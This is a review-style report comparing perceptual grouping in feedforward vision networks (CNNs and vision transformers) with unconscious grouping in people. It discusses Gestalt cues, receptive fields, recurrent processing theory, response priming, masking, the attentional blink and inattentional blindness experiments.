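# Grouping in feedforward vision networks compared with unconscious grouping in people

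## Grouping cues, unconscious perception and feedforward networks

Perceptual grouping is treating separate elements of an image as parts of one unit. For example, people see columns in a grid of dots spaced 10 millimetres apart vertically and 15 millimetres apart horizontally, although nothing joins the dots. The Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer described effects like this in 1923. Psychologists have since found that some arrangements still affect people as groups when they report not seeing the display at all, while other kinds of grouping seem to fail without awareness. Artificial neural networks that recognise objects in images also group elements in some ways and not in others. If the kinds of grouping that succeed and fail in these networks closely match those in unconscious perception, that might help explain what sort of processing unconscious grouping needs.

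For displays that people do see, the measurements are good. Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, review experiments in which Michael Kubovy and colleagues showed people dot lattices for 300 milliseconds and asked which way the dots lined up. The odds of an answer depended only on the ratio of the competing distances:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{rows})}{p(\text{columns})} = -\alpha\left(\frac{d_{\text{rows}}}{d_{\text{columns}}} - 1\right)$$

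Here $d_{\text{rows}}$ is the spacing between neighbours in a row, $d_{\text{columns}}$ is the spacing between neighbours in a column, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that differs from person to person. When the two spacings are equal, people are equally likely to see rows or columns. When one spacing is more than about 1.5 times the other, they almost never see the wider-spaced grouping.

Grouping by proximity depends on how far apart elements appear to be, not simply on their distances in the retinal image. In a 1964 experiment that Wagemans and colleagues describe, Rock and Brosgole hung luminous beads in a dark room, closer together vertically than horizontally. They then slanted the array until the beads were closer together horizontally in the retinal image. Observers using one eye took the array to be upright and saw rows, but with both eyes open they noticed the slant and saw columns.

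All of this relies on people's reports of what they see, and someone who reports seeing no dots cannot report whether they form columns. In such cases, researchers look for an effect that only grouped dots would produce. If unseen dots arranged in columns make a person respond faster to visible vertical stripes, and the same dots spaced equally do not, the person has in some sense grouped them. Unconscious grouping here means grouping that affects behaviour or brain signals even though the person reports not seeing the grouped display.

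A network that names objects does not report columns either, so the experimenter has to choose a readout, which is a method for inferring from the network's activity or output that it has grouped something. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, trained a linear classifier on the activity of each layer of a network to tell displays with a chain of aligned elements from displays without one. One could do the same with rows and columns. A classifier that succeeds shows that the layer carries the information in an easily usable form, but not that the network uses it when naming objects.

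### The cues

A grouping cue is a relation between elements that makes them group. Proximity groups elements that are near each other, as in the dot lattice. Similarity groups elements that are alike in colour, size or orientation, so an evenly spaced lattice also breaks into columns if its columns alternate between red and green. Connectedness groups elements that touch or share a border, like the bristles, metal band and handle of a paintbrush. Good continuation groups segments along one smooth path, which is why an X looks like two crossing lines rather than two angles meeting at a point. Closure groups elements that together form a closed figure. Symmetry groups contours that mirror each other. Common region groups elements inside the same boundary.

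Figure-ground assignment means deciding which side of an edge is the object and which is background. Wagemans and colleagues distinguish it from grouping because grouping determines what the elements of a scene are, while figure-ground assignment determines their shape and their place in depth. The two interact closely enough that most research on one is relevant to the other.

Each grouping cue holds only when other things are equal, and cues compete. In an example from Wagemans and colleagues, the two crossing lines look like two touching angles once added contours close off the two sides.

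### How the networks process an image

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. The first layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN) has a set of small filters, say three pixels by three. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the pixel values under a filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces a map of these sums, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network typically sets negative values to zero and shrinks the map, either by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time (the stride) or by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting stack of maps, and this repeats until the last layer produces a score for each object category. Training adjusts the weights to make these scores correct.

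A unit in the first layer therefore depends on a patch of nine pixels and nothing else. Units higher up depend on more of the image, and the region that can influence a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels for a network of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

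$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Three layers of three-pixel filters with a stride of 1 give each final unit a receptive field 7 pixels wide. A stride of 2 in the first layer raises the width to 11. If the dots of the lattice are small and stand 20 pixels apart, no unit in either network receives input from two of them, so no unit's response can depend on their spacing. Widely used CNNs are much deeper. Araujo and colleagues give widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, against a standard input 224 pixels wide. These are upper limits, because pixels near the centre of the field have far more routes to the unit than pixels at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell-shaped curve across the field and that the part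 with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

A vision transformer (ViT) has no such slow widening. In the design of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the network first cuts the image into square patches; an image 224 pixels wide gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, a vector, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. One extra vector, belonging to no patch, goes in at the start to collect information for the final classification. Each layer then does two things. In the attention step the network computes from every vector a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and compares the query of patch $i$ with the key of every patch $j$:

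$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, and patch $i$ receives the sum of all the values $v_j$ in those proportions. Several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, run side by side. The second step is a small network that transforms each patch's vector separately.

In a vision transformer (ViT), two dots in opposite corners of the lattice can affect each other's vectors in the first layer, but whether they do depends on training. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far away the heavily weighted patches were, averaging over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads drew on the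 whole image. Large ViTs trained only on the smaller ImageNet collection did not develop the local heads, whereas a CNN's early layers are local by design.

All this traffic between patches looks rather like a conversation among neighbours, and it may seem odd to class a ViT as feedforward, that is, as a network in which signals pass once from input to output with no loops. The test is where the signals go. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, define lateral connections as those that return an area's output to the same area, to influence its next step, and feedback connections as those that carry it down to a lower area. A ViT has neither. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

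$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

with MSA for the attention step, MLP for the small network and LN for a rescaling of the numbers. Everything in layer $\ell$ comes from layer $\ell-1$. All patches update together from the old values, and nothing that happens in layer 6 can revise layer 5. The number of layers is also fixed, at twelve in the base model, whether the image is a blank wall or a crowd.

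Still, twelve layers allow twelve rounds of exchange, and a ViT could in principle use them to pass information from patch to patch. Feedforward and recurrent networks differ less in what they can compute than in how they are wired. Any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps can be turned into an equivalent feedforward network by copying it once for each step and stacking the copies. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes from this that no task strictly requires recurrence. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but point out that the stacked network may be far too deep to fit inside a skull. Claims about what "a single pass" can do therefore make sense only for a pass of limited depth.

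### The first pass through visual cortex

Visual signals reach the cortex at the primary visual area, V1, then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons have small receptive fields and respond to simple features such as the orientation of an edge. Neurons in later areas have larger receptive fields and respond to more complex shapes, much like units in the later layers of a CNN. Signals reach IT quickly. According to the review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, a weighted sum of the spikes that IT neurons fire between 100 and 150 milliseconds after an object appears is enough to identify it, even when its position, size or lighting changes somewhat. Doshi and colleagues used in effect the same linear readout on their network.

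Unlike either kind of network, the cortex continues processing after the first feedforward sweep. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) used the response times of neurons to distinguish this sweep from later recurrent processing, in which lateral signals within an area and feedback from higher areas alter what the neurons respond to. Recurrent processing seems to matter for whether an animal notices what is in front of it. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001) found that when monkeys failed to detect a stimulus, the V1 response was selectively weaker after 100 milliseconds. This result is a correlation, and it concerns detection by monkeys, who cannot describe what they see.

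Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, has built a theory of grouping on this division of labour. *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision* (Roelfsema and Houtkamp, 2011) defines base grouping as grouping coded by single neurons that respond to combinations of features. For example, a neuron that fires for a red horizontal line groups redness with orientation, and some IT neurons fire only when eyes, nose and mouth appear in the right arrangement. These neurons get their selectivity from feedforward connections, so the first pass computes base groupings across the whole image at once.

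There are also more possible objects than neurons, so no brain could keep a dedicated cell for every curve that a dropped piece of string might form. For objects without dedicated cells, Roelfsema and Houtkamp propose incremental grouping. Neurons that respond to one part of an object raise their firing rate, and lateral and feedback connections spread the increase to neurons that respond to adjoining parts, but only to those that the image has already activated. If element 1 groups with element 2, and 2 with 3, the increase spreads from 1 to 3 without any neuron that codes the whole object. This takes time, as experiments on tracing curves show. In the dot lattice, a neuron that responds to a short vertical run of dots would supply a base grouping. Determining whether two dots at opposite ends of a long column belong together might need the slower process.

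### From recurrent processing to a conjecture about networks

Recurrent processing theory, developed by Roelfsema's co-author Victor Lamme, holds that visual experience arises when recurrent processing occurs in visual cortex. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) argues that the feedforward sweep extracts features, sorts shapes into categories such as faces, and forms base groupings, all without consciousness. In his view, combining distant features into objects with a layout requires recurrent signals, and conscious experience arises with them. He reasons in part that anything the cortex does just as well when a stimulus goes unseen cannot be sufficient for seeing it. He acknowledges that his summary is simplified and that some findings conflict, such as those on whether illusory contours survive when the display is invisible. Supporters of rival theories object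 that even a fully organised visual representation stays unconscious until other brain systems access it or represent it again.

Roelfsema's distinction and Lamme's theory together lead to the conjecture that unconscious grouping is the grouping that a single feedforward pass can do. If so, feedforward networks should show the same strengths and gaps as people who do not consciously see the display. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* comes close to this conjecture when it notes that fast, pre-attentive grouping in people appears to rely on feedforward computation, a strategy that convolutional networks share.

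People may fail to report a display because masking or suppression makes it invisible, or because it is visible but unattended. The masking list contains the cues that still group elements in the first case, and the inattention list contains those that still do so in the second. Lamme argues that masking disrupts recurrent processing but inattention does not, so people in some sense see the unattended display but fail to access it. If he is right, the cues that group elements in feedforward networks should match the masking list but include only some of the cues on the inattention list.

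For some cues the conjecture gives a fairly definite prediction. Proximity and similarity over short distances should survive masking and appear in networks, since a unit whose receptive field spans a few dots can respond to their spacing or colour. Connectedness should do poorly both under masking and in networks, because it is hard to compute in one pass, as *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions* notes. So should symmetry, if the brain has no neurons tuned to it, as *The symmetry-induced numerosity illusion depends on visual attention* claims. Lamme reports that the neural signals of figure-ground assignment vanish under masking, so the conjecture predicts that feedforward networks should lack it too. Good continuation is harder to place because whether it needs one pass or many seems to depend on the display. Roelfsema and Houtkamp cite displays in which a path of aligned elements pops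 out at once, and others in which longer lines take longer to follow.

A network's architecture does not by itself determine what it can group. Doshi and colleagues took a version of AlexNet trained only on photographs of objects and tested it on chains of aligned elements. Their classifier got at most 68 per cent right, where guessing gives 50. After further training on the contour task itself, the same architecture, which has no lateral or feedback connections, reached 94.3 per cent. If "what a single pass can do" means the higher figure, very few gaps may be left for the conjecture to explain. The 68 per cent is probably fairer to compare with human performance, since people do not learn to see contours by practising on such displays, though they do learn from much more than labelled photographs.

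## How grouping is tested in people who do not report seeing the display

In response priming, an earlier display speeds up or slows down the response to a later, visible one. This can show that the elements of the earlier display affected the person as a group. It is harder to show that the person did not see that display, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what should count as evidence of this.

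### Response priming

Suppose a woman presses one key for columns of dots and another for rows. She responds as fast as she can to a clearly visible target. Shortly before it, another pattern, the prime, flashes up for about 12 milliseconds. The prime is consistent if it calls for the same key as the target and inconsistent if it calls for the other key. The priming effect is the difference between the mean response times:

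$$\text{priming effect} = RT_{\text{inconsistent}} - RT_{\text{consistent}}$$

In an arrow experiment in *Comparing unconscious processing during continuous flash suppression and meta-contrast masking*, people who rated the prime's visibility as zero took 606 milliseconds to respond when the arrows pointed the same way and 49 milliseconds longer when they did not.

The prime starts the response assigned to it. Schmidt, Haberkamp and Schmidt (2011), in *Dos and don'ts in response priming research*, cite recordings from over the motor cortex in which people first prepare the hand assigned to the prime, and only later switch to the hand assigned to the target. When people point instead of pressing keys, the finger may start towards a misleading prime and change direction partway. *Measuring unconscious cognition* describes this even in people who could identify the prime only at chance. The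 effect grows with the interval between prime and target, up to about 100 milliseconds, because a longer interval lets the wrong response get further before the target takes over. Because prime and target control the response strictly in turn, Schmidt and colleagues think that the feedforward sweep drives the effect. If they are right, response priming is a good measure to compare with a feedforward network.

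To test grouping, the experimenter needs primes whose individual elements do not reveal the correct response. A square lattice with alternating red and green columns contains the same dots as one with alternating rows, so no single dot indicates which key to press. If the column prime speeds up the response to columns, the person's visual system must have related at least neighbouring dots to each other. Schmidt and colleagues add that the priming effect grows faster with the interval when grouping is strong than when it is weak, so experimenters can use it to compare grouping cues.

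A missing priming effect is harder to interpret. Many experimenters hide the prime by making it fainter or briefer, which also shrinks the priming effect. When a separate mask comes between prime and target, the effect can reverse at intervals above 100 milliseconds, so that people respond faster after inconsistent primes. An experiment that uses only one interval might find no effect because that interval falls where the effect changes from positive to negative. Schmidt and colleagues recommend testing at least three intervals. A null result at one interval is therefore a poor reason to leave a cue off the masking list.

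### Tests of awareness

Researchers can ask people whether they saw a display by using the perceptual awareness scale, on which people rate each display from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear image). A display rated 1 counts as subjectively invisible. But people understand the labels differently, and a cautious person may give a rating of 1 when she had a faint impression that she did not trust.

In an objective test, the experimenter makes people answer on every trial and checks whether they do better than guessing. Let $H$ be the proportion of trials with a display on which the person answers "yes, there was one", and $F$ the proportion of trials without a display on which she gives the same answer. Signal detection theory separates her sensitivity, $d'$, from her caution, $c$:

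$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It converts 0.5 to 0 and 0.84 to about 1. Someone who says "yes" on 16 per cent of the trials with a display and 2 per cent of those without says "no" nearly all the time, yet her $d'$ is about 1. She is sensitive to the display but very cautious about saying "yes", with a $c$ of about 1.5.

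A display is objectively invisible when $d'$ is zero. People often rate displays as unseen when their $d'$ is above zero, and Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) report in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* that the brain represents these displays differently from objectively invisible ones. Some studies use both people's reports and an objective test. In *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression*, Koivisto and Grassini (2018) found that when people reported no awareness of an arrow, they guessed its direction at chance, but it still primed their responses.

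No finite number of trials can prove that $d'$ is exactly zero, and even a $d'$ of zero would rule out awareness only if the test picked up every trace of it. Schmidt and colleagues prefer to look for conditions in which visibility and priming change in opposite directions. In metacontrast masking, the target is a hollow shape that fits closely around the prime and hides it. With suitable displays, the prime is hardest to see when the target follows it by about 50 milliseconds. As the interval grows towards 50 milliseconds, people see the prime less well, but it affects their responses more. Leftover awareness of the prime could hardly produce that pattern on its own.

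Objective tests may also be too strict. If an unseen arrow can bias a key press, it can presumably bias a guess too, so a $d'$ above zero does not prove that the person saw anything. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* makes this argument. In its experiment, primes that people rated as invisible changed their faster responses by 10 milliseconds and did not affect their slower ones, so these effects can be small and short-lived.

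Researchers who rely on ratings also face a selection problem, because they often keep only the trials on which people reported seeing nothing. Since reports are noisy, people will have glimpsed the display on some of those trials, and the researchers then mistake the effects of a glimpse for unconscious processing.

### Ways of hiding a display

In sandwich masking, patterns appear immediately before and after the display, which lasts at most a few tens of milliseconds because it becomes visible if left on for longer. If masking disrupts recurrent processing, as Lamme holds, the later pattern causes most of the disruption, because lower areas are already responding to it by the time higher areas send back signals about the display. The feedforward sweep has passed by then and should be largely intact, although the earlier pattern may weaken the response to the display from the start.

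Continuous flash suppression (CFS) works through competition between the eyes. One eye is shown the display and the other is shown a stream of high-contrast patterns that change about every 100 milliseconds. In the study that introduced the method, people saw no part of a grey image for three minutes on about 15 per cent of trials, according to *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression* (Faivre, Berthet and Kouider, 2014). More often the display becomes visible after some seconds, and in the reviewers' experience about one person in twenty is partly or wholly immune to the suppression. Long displays let researchers study processes that they cannot study with masking, such as the processing of motion.

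CFS probably interferes earlier in visual processing than masking does. Faivre and colleagues cite brain imaging in which it reduced activity as early as V1. A grouping cue may therefore fail under CFS because too little information about the display reached the cortex, in which case the failure would not show whether the cue needs recurrent processing. Results also vary more with CFS than with other methods, according to *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, and some popular uses of it are hard to interpret. Many studies measure how quickly a display breaks through suppression, but people may detect one display sooner than another because they saw part of it first.

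Colour-opponent flicker, or chromatic flicker fusion, hides an image without a mask or competition between the eyes. The screen alternates rapidly between the image and a copy with the colours swapped, such as a red face on green and a green face on red. If the two colours are equally bright, they fuse and people see a plain field. Presumably, early neurons can still follow some of the alternation, while any process that needs a lasting colour difference gets no signal. In *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible*, Fogelson, Kohler and colleagues (2014) showed people faces and tools hidden by CFS or by this flicker. The way brain activity encoded the unseen object's category differed greatly between the two methods, so the brain can process equally invisible displays quite differently.

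In attentional blink and inattentional blindness experiments, the display itself is easy to see. In an attentional blink experiment, people look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures, and they often miss the second if it follows the first within about half a second. The usual explanation is a late bottleneck, in which the visual system goes on analysing the second target while the processes that would make it reportable are occupied with the first. Performance never falls to chance, even in experiments designed to make the blink as strong as possible.

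Inattentional blindness is the failure to report an unexpected object in plain view while busy with something else. In the best-known example, about half of the people counting basketball passes missed a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Each person can supply only one useful trial, because afterwards they know that something odd may appear. Some grouping seems to happen even when people don't report what was shown. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, people who reported no shape still showed a different signal at the back of the head for shapes made of short line segments than for randomly oriented segments, about 160 to 220 milliseconds after the segments appeared.

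### Lamme's four levels

In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme ranks these methods. He classes a display as fully invisible when masking, CFS or a similar method brings $d'$ to zero, and he puts everything that happens under anaesthesia in the same category. At this level the visual system does only what the feedforward sweep can do, from extracting features to forming base groupings.

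A display is subjectively invisible when people deny seeing it but their answers about it are still better than chance. Most masking and CFS experiments fall into this category because $d'$ is rarely exactly zero. Lamme thinks local features begin to interact under these conditions, so that the brightness or colour of one region affects how the visual system processes its neighbour. He allows that the visual system may also make some inferences, such as working out a surface's colour despite coloured lighting or filling in an illusory contour (an edge that people see where the image has none). Experiments on both have given conflicting results.

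The next case is unattended displays, as in the attentional blink and inattentional blindness. On Lamme's account, the visual system fully processes these displays, including grouping distant elements and assigning figure and ground. Seeing and attending to a display, he argues, adds only the ability to remember it, make decisions about it and report it.

Lamme counts an unattended display as potentially visible because the person could see it by attending to it, whereas no effort would reveal a masked one. He would draw the line between unconscious and conscious vision so that unattended displays fall on the conscious side. A critic can answer that being able to see something is different from seeing it now. In global neuronal workspace theory, a display becomes conscious when its signal spreads widely through the brain, and unattended displays are "preconscious", meaning unconscious until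 attention amplifies them.

Because theorists disagree about where to draw this line, this report lists cues tested under masking separately from cues tested under inattention. If a cue produces grouping during the attentional blink but not under masking, a workspace theorist would call that grouping unconscious, while Lamme would probably call it conscious grouping that the person failed to report. A single list of "cues that group without awareness" would require choosing between these views before comparing people with networks.

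### Masking and the attentional blink in one experiment

Lamme's ordering depends on the claim that masking interferes with visual processing and inattention does not. Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this claim with Kanizsa figures in *Perceptual integration without conscious access* (preprint 2016, final version 2017). These figures consist of discs, each with a wedge cut out, placed so that people see a bright shape with illusory contours lying across the discs. In control figures, the wedges point elsewhere and no such shape appears.

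Eleven people looked for the illusory shape in two black targets within a stream of red pictures while electrodes on their scalps recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG). A linear classifier used the voltages at each moment to classify what the person was looking at as a Kanizsa figure or a control. It performed best about 264 milliseconds after the figure appeared. Across pairs of figures, the classifier's performance at that point predicted people's performance.

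Strong masks destroyed this signal. The classifier could still tell high-contrast figures from low-contrast ones at 80 to 90 milliseconds, so the masks had not wiped out the display entirely. The attentional blink made people worse at the task but had no significant effect on the signal at 264 milliseconds. The blink did weaken a later signal, at about 406 milliseconds, which varied with people's answers. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that the brain can organise fragments into a whole without the person having conscious access to the result.

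However, the masks reduced performance to about chance while the blink only lowered it, so masking may have been more disruptive simply because it was stronger. In a control experiment with weaker masks, the early signal fell along with performance, but there were only six participants.

In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) made the comparison between masking and the attentional blink fair by adjusting the contrast of the masks until people detected the illusion equally well in both. They also matched how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. They analysed data from 30 people, after excluding one who found even the easy trials too hard and two who showed almost no attentional blink.

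Each target had six elements. Three were cut-out discs that formed an illusory triangle when aligned. The other three were white circles with two short lines attached, and when these lines pointed at each other they marked out a triangle without any illusion. This second triangle let Noorman and colleagues measure the response to collinearity (segments lying along a common line) separately from the response to the illusion. They measured local contrast by turning the whole display upside down, which changed which places had high contrast.

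A new picture came up every 100 milliseconds. The second target lasted 17 milliseconds and followed the first after 200 or 300 milliseconds, to produce a blink, or after 900, to avoid one. On half the trials, three masks of 17 milliseconds each came straight after it. People then said whether each target had contained the illusory triangle. Classifiers trained on the EEG gave these results for the second target:

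| Signal | Time after the target appeared | Under masking | During the attentional blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 75–95 ms | Very slightly weaker | No reliable change |
| Collinearity | 140–190 ms | Much weaker | Weaker, but less so |
| Kanizsa illusion, early | 200–250 ms | Much weaker | Weaker, but less so |
| Kanizsa illusion, late | 375–475 ms | Weaker | Weaker to the same degree |

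The late illusion signal followed people's performance, as in the earlier study, but the early signal did not. The early signal was clearly lower under masking than during the attentional blink, although people performed equally well in both, so the strength of the treatment cannot explain the difference. The blink did still reduce the early signal. Fahrenfort and colleagues had not detected this reduction, probably because they had so few participants. Lamme's statement that inattention leaves visual processing essentially unaffected now looks too strong, at least for the response to the figure as a whole.

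Noorman and colleagues then tried to isolate the part of the early signal that reflects the illusion rather than collinearity. They trained one classifier on illusory triangles and another on plain triangles, and tested both on the illusion. Under masking the two did equally well, so nothing specific to the illusion was left. During the blink, the classifier trained on the illusion did better, and its advantage was not measurably smaller than without the blink. The evidence that masking and the blink differ in this way is modest, with a p-value of 0.039 and a Bayes factor of 2.2, meaning the data are only about twice as likely if the difference is real as if it is not.

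Noorman and colleagues suggest that the collinearity signal depends on lateral connections and the illusion-specific signal on both lateral and feedback connections. EEG shows when a signal appears and roughly where on the scalp, but not which connections carry it. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the experiment never directly tested the proposed roles of these connections. Another pointed out that both triangles have the same shape, so a classifier might pick up a response to triangles in general at the stage labelled "collinearity". Noorman and colleagues now acknowledge this possibility in the paper.

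People's perception of the display was also not strictly unconscious, since they did better than chance in both conditions. To avoid the selection problem with "unseen" trials, Noorman and colleagues averaged over all trials, including those on which people answered correctly. The averages therefore cannot settle whether the early signal survived on the trials where someone missed the triangle. The experiment does establish that masking and inattention can leave people equally bad at a task for different reasons. It also gives good reason to expect grouping by some cues, including illusory contours, to survive inattention better than masking.

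### Does inattention remove awareness?

Researchers usually identify inattentional blindness by asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and they count those who say "no" as having seen nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked one more question in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, the largest set of experiments on the subject so far, with about 25,000 people online.

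In Experiment 1, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross for 200 milliseconds, near the edge of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues then told them that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those 107, 63.6 per cent chose the correct side, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

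Since each person contributes a single trial, Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers as if they came from one "super subject". The pooled non-noticers answered "left" 72.6 per cent of the time when the line was on the left and 45.5 per cent of the time when it was on the right. A choice between two sides is easier than a yes-or-no question, so the formula for $d'$ gets an extra divisor:

$$d' = \frac{z(0.726) - z(0.455)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.51$$

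The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.16 to 0.85. Other people who reported noticing nothing could name the line's colour better than chance ($d' = 0.38$). Even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing located the line with a $d'$ of 0.34.

Some trials in the later experiments had no unexpected object, which made it possible to measure how cautious people were about saying they had noticed something. In Experiment 5, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the walls. About 71 per cent of people who were shown the shape said they had noticed something, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not. That gives a $c$ of 0.45, a clear leaning towards "no". On this evidence, a "no" does not establish that the person saw nothing. Nartker and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that inattention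 reduces awareness without abolishing it.

People who think that inattention does remove awareness have several replies. One reviewer of Nartker and colleagues estimated how many people the new question would reclassify. In Experiment 1, 39 non-noticers chose the wrong side, so about 39 of the 68 who chose correctly were probably guessing too. That leaves 29 who knew something, and counting them as noticers lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. On this reading, most non-noticers were blind to the line. Nartker and colleagues answer that this calculation assumes people either see a thing or do not, when many may have had a weak impression that helped them only sometimes. Pooled data cannot show whether a few people saw the line well or many saw it poorly.

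The same reviewer doubted the result for the 204 highly confident non-noticers. Eighteen of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, which suggests that they misread a question, and 14 of those 18 were right. The reviewer expected $d'$ to fall to about zero without these 14. But dropping only the people who answered correctly would be unfair, and removing all 18 would lower $d'$ by less.

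A more serious gap is the lack of a final trial on which people attend to the unexpected object. Without one, it is unclear whether some non-noticers missed the line because it was faint on their screen or because they looked away, in which case their answers would be weak evidence about attention. The remaining sensitivity in Experiment 5 was also tiny, with a $d'$ of 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, and there was no reliable sensitivity to location. These results are compatible with the view that inattention removes nearly all awareness.

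Another reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might be a form of subliminal priming. In masked priming, people also deny seeing something and then guess better than chance, and few would conclude that they saw it. Nartker and colleagues reply that a deliberate judgement about an object's features is normally a sign of conscious perception, and that anyone who thinks otherwise needs a special reason. The timing gives some support to their view. Response priming acts within fractions of a second, whereas these people answered two other questions before they were asked about the line, so whatever guided their choice had lasted for several seconds. However, the experiments do not rule out unconscious traces that last that long.

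These experiments did not test grouping, since people judged single lines and simple shapes, but they do affect what a place on the inattention list can mean. If elements group in people who deny noticing them, how far one trusts their denial determines whether the grouping counts as happening without awareness or only without a report. Most studies of grouping under inattentional blindness have tested too few people to check whether such denials are accurate.

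## Proximity, similarity and connectedness

In *Processing without noticing in inattentional blindness*, Wood and Simons (2019) repeated two classic experiments on unnoticed displays with large online samples of 260 and 448 people. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data. In one of the original experiments, an unnoticed word had made people more likely to use that word when completing a word fragment. Wood and Simons found no such effect. In the other, a pattern formed by unnoticed dots had changed people's judgements of length, and Wood and Simons replicated this effect.

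### Unnoticed dots

The dot experiment comes from *Perception without attention* (Moore and Egeth, 1997). Mack, Rock and colleagues had found that many people busy with another task could not report how background elements grouped, and had concluded that grouping requires attention. Moore and Egeth looked for a side effect of grouping instead of asking people to report it.

Moore and Egeth showed people two horizontal lines and asked which was longer. *Perceptual grouping and attention* describes a background filled with black and white discs. On the critical trial the two lines were equally long, and the black discs formed a shape like a railway track running into the distance. Solid converging lines produce the Ponzo illusion, in which the horizontal line nearer the narrow end looks longer. Most people did not report the track, but their answers still shifted in the direction of the illusion.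 Moore and Egeth got a similar result with dots arranged like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of a line change its apparent length. They concluded that people group the dots without attention but may not store the pattern in memory.

The effect can be small. In its own version of the experiment, *Perceptual grouping and attention* placed 14 red or green discs among 259 white ones, so that the coloured discs formed an upright or inverted V. While judging the lines, people also watched a stream of letters for a red letter or, in half the cases, a green one. The analysis covers 36 people who did not report the V and could judge real differences in length. When the V had the colour they were looking for, 58 per cent of their answers agreed with the illusion, where chance is 50. When it had the other colour, 52 per cent did, with a standard error of 2 points, which is no real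 evidence that people grouped the discs. After the experimenter told them about the V, the figures rose to 70 and 64 per cent. People may therefore need to pay some attention to the colour that defines a group, even when they group without noticing.

It is also unclear whether people really missed the pattern. Howard Egeth later worked with Nartker and colleagues on the experiments in which people who denied noticing an object could often say where it was. Someone with a faint impression of converging dots might likewise show the illusion and still answer "no" when asked about a V.

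Studies of people with brain damage avoid some of this difficulty. People with neglect fail to attend to one side of space. Shomstein, Kimchi and colleagues (2010) had such patients judge whether a target on the side they could attend to had changed, while the grouping of irrelevant elements on the neglected side either changed or stayed the same. A change in grouping affected the patients' judgements as much as healthy people's, even in patients with severe attentional deficits.

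Attention seems to matter more for connectedness. Thin lines joining pairs of dots make a cloud of dots look less numerous, presumably because people partly count the pairs. Pomè, Caponi and Burr (2021), in *The Grouping-Induced Numerosity Illusion Is Attention-Dependent*, found that this illusion shrank when people had to do a colour task at the same time. It therefore seems reasonable to put proximity and similarity on the inattention list, though the evidence for similarity is more direct. Connectedness also belongs there, although diverting attention weakens its effect.

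### Masked rows and columns

Montoro, Luna and Ortells (2014), in *Subliminal Gestalt grouping*, used sandwich masking to hide patterns, or primes, whose elements formed a vertical or horizontal arrangement. The elements were grouped by proximity in one experiment and by similarity in the other. In both experiments, people responded faster to a visible target when its orientation matched the prime's. Montoro and colleagues report that people were unaware of the primes, based on a separate block of trials in which people guessed the primes' orientation and a detection test given to a different group. This leaves some room for doubt, because neither test measured what a person saw on the trials that produced the priming. In a later paper, *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*, Prieto, Montoro and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers attribute most findings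 of this kind to flawed methods and questionable assumptions about what counts as unconscious.

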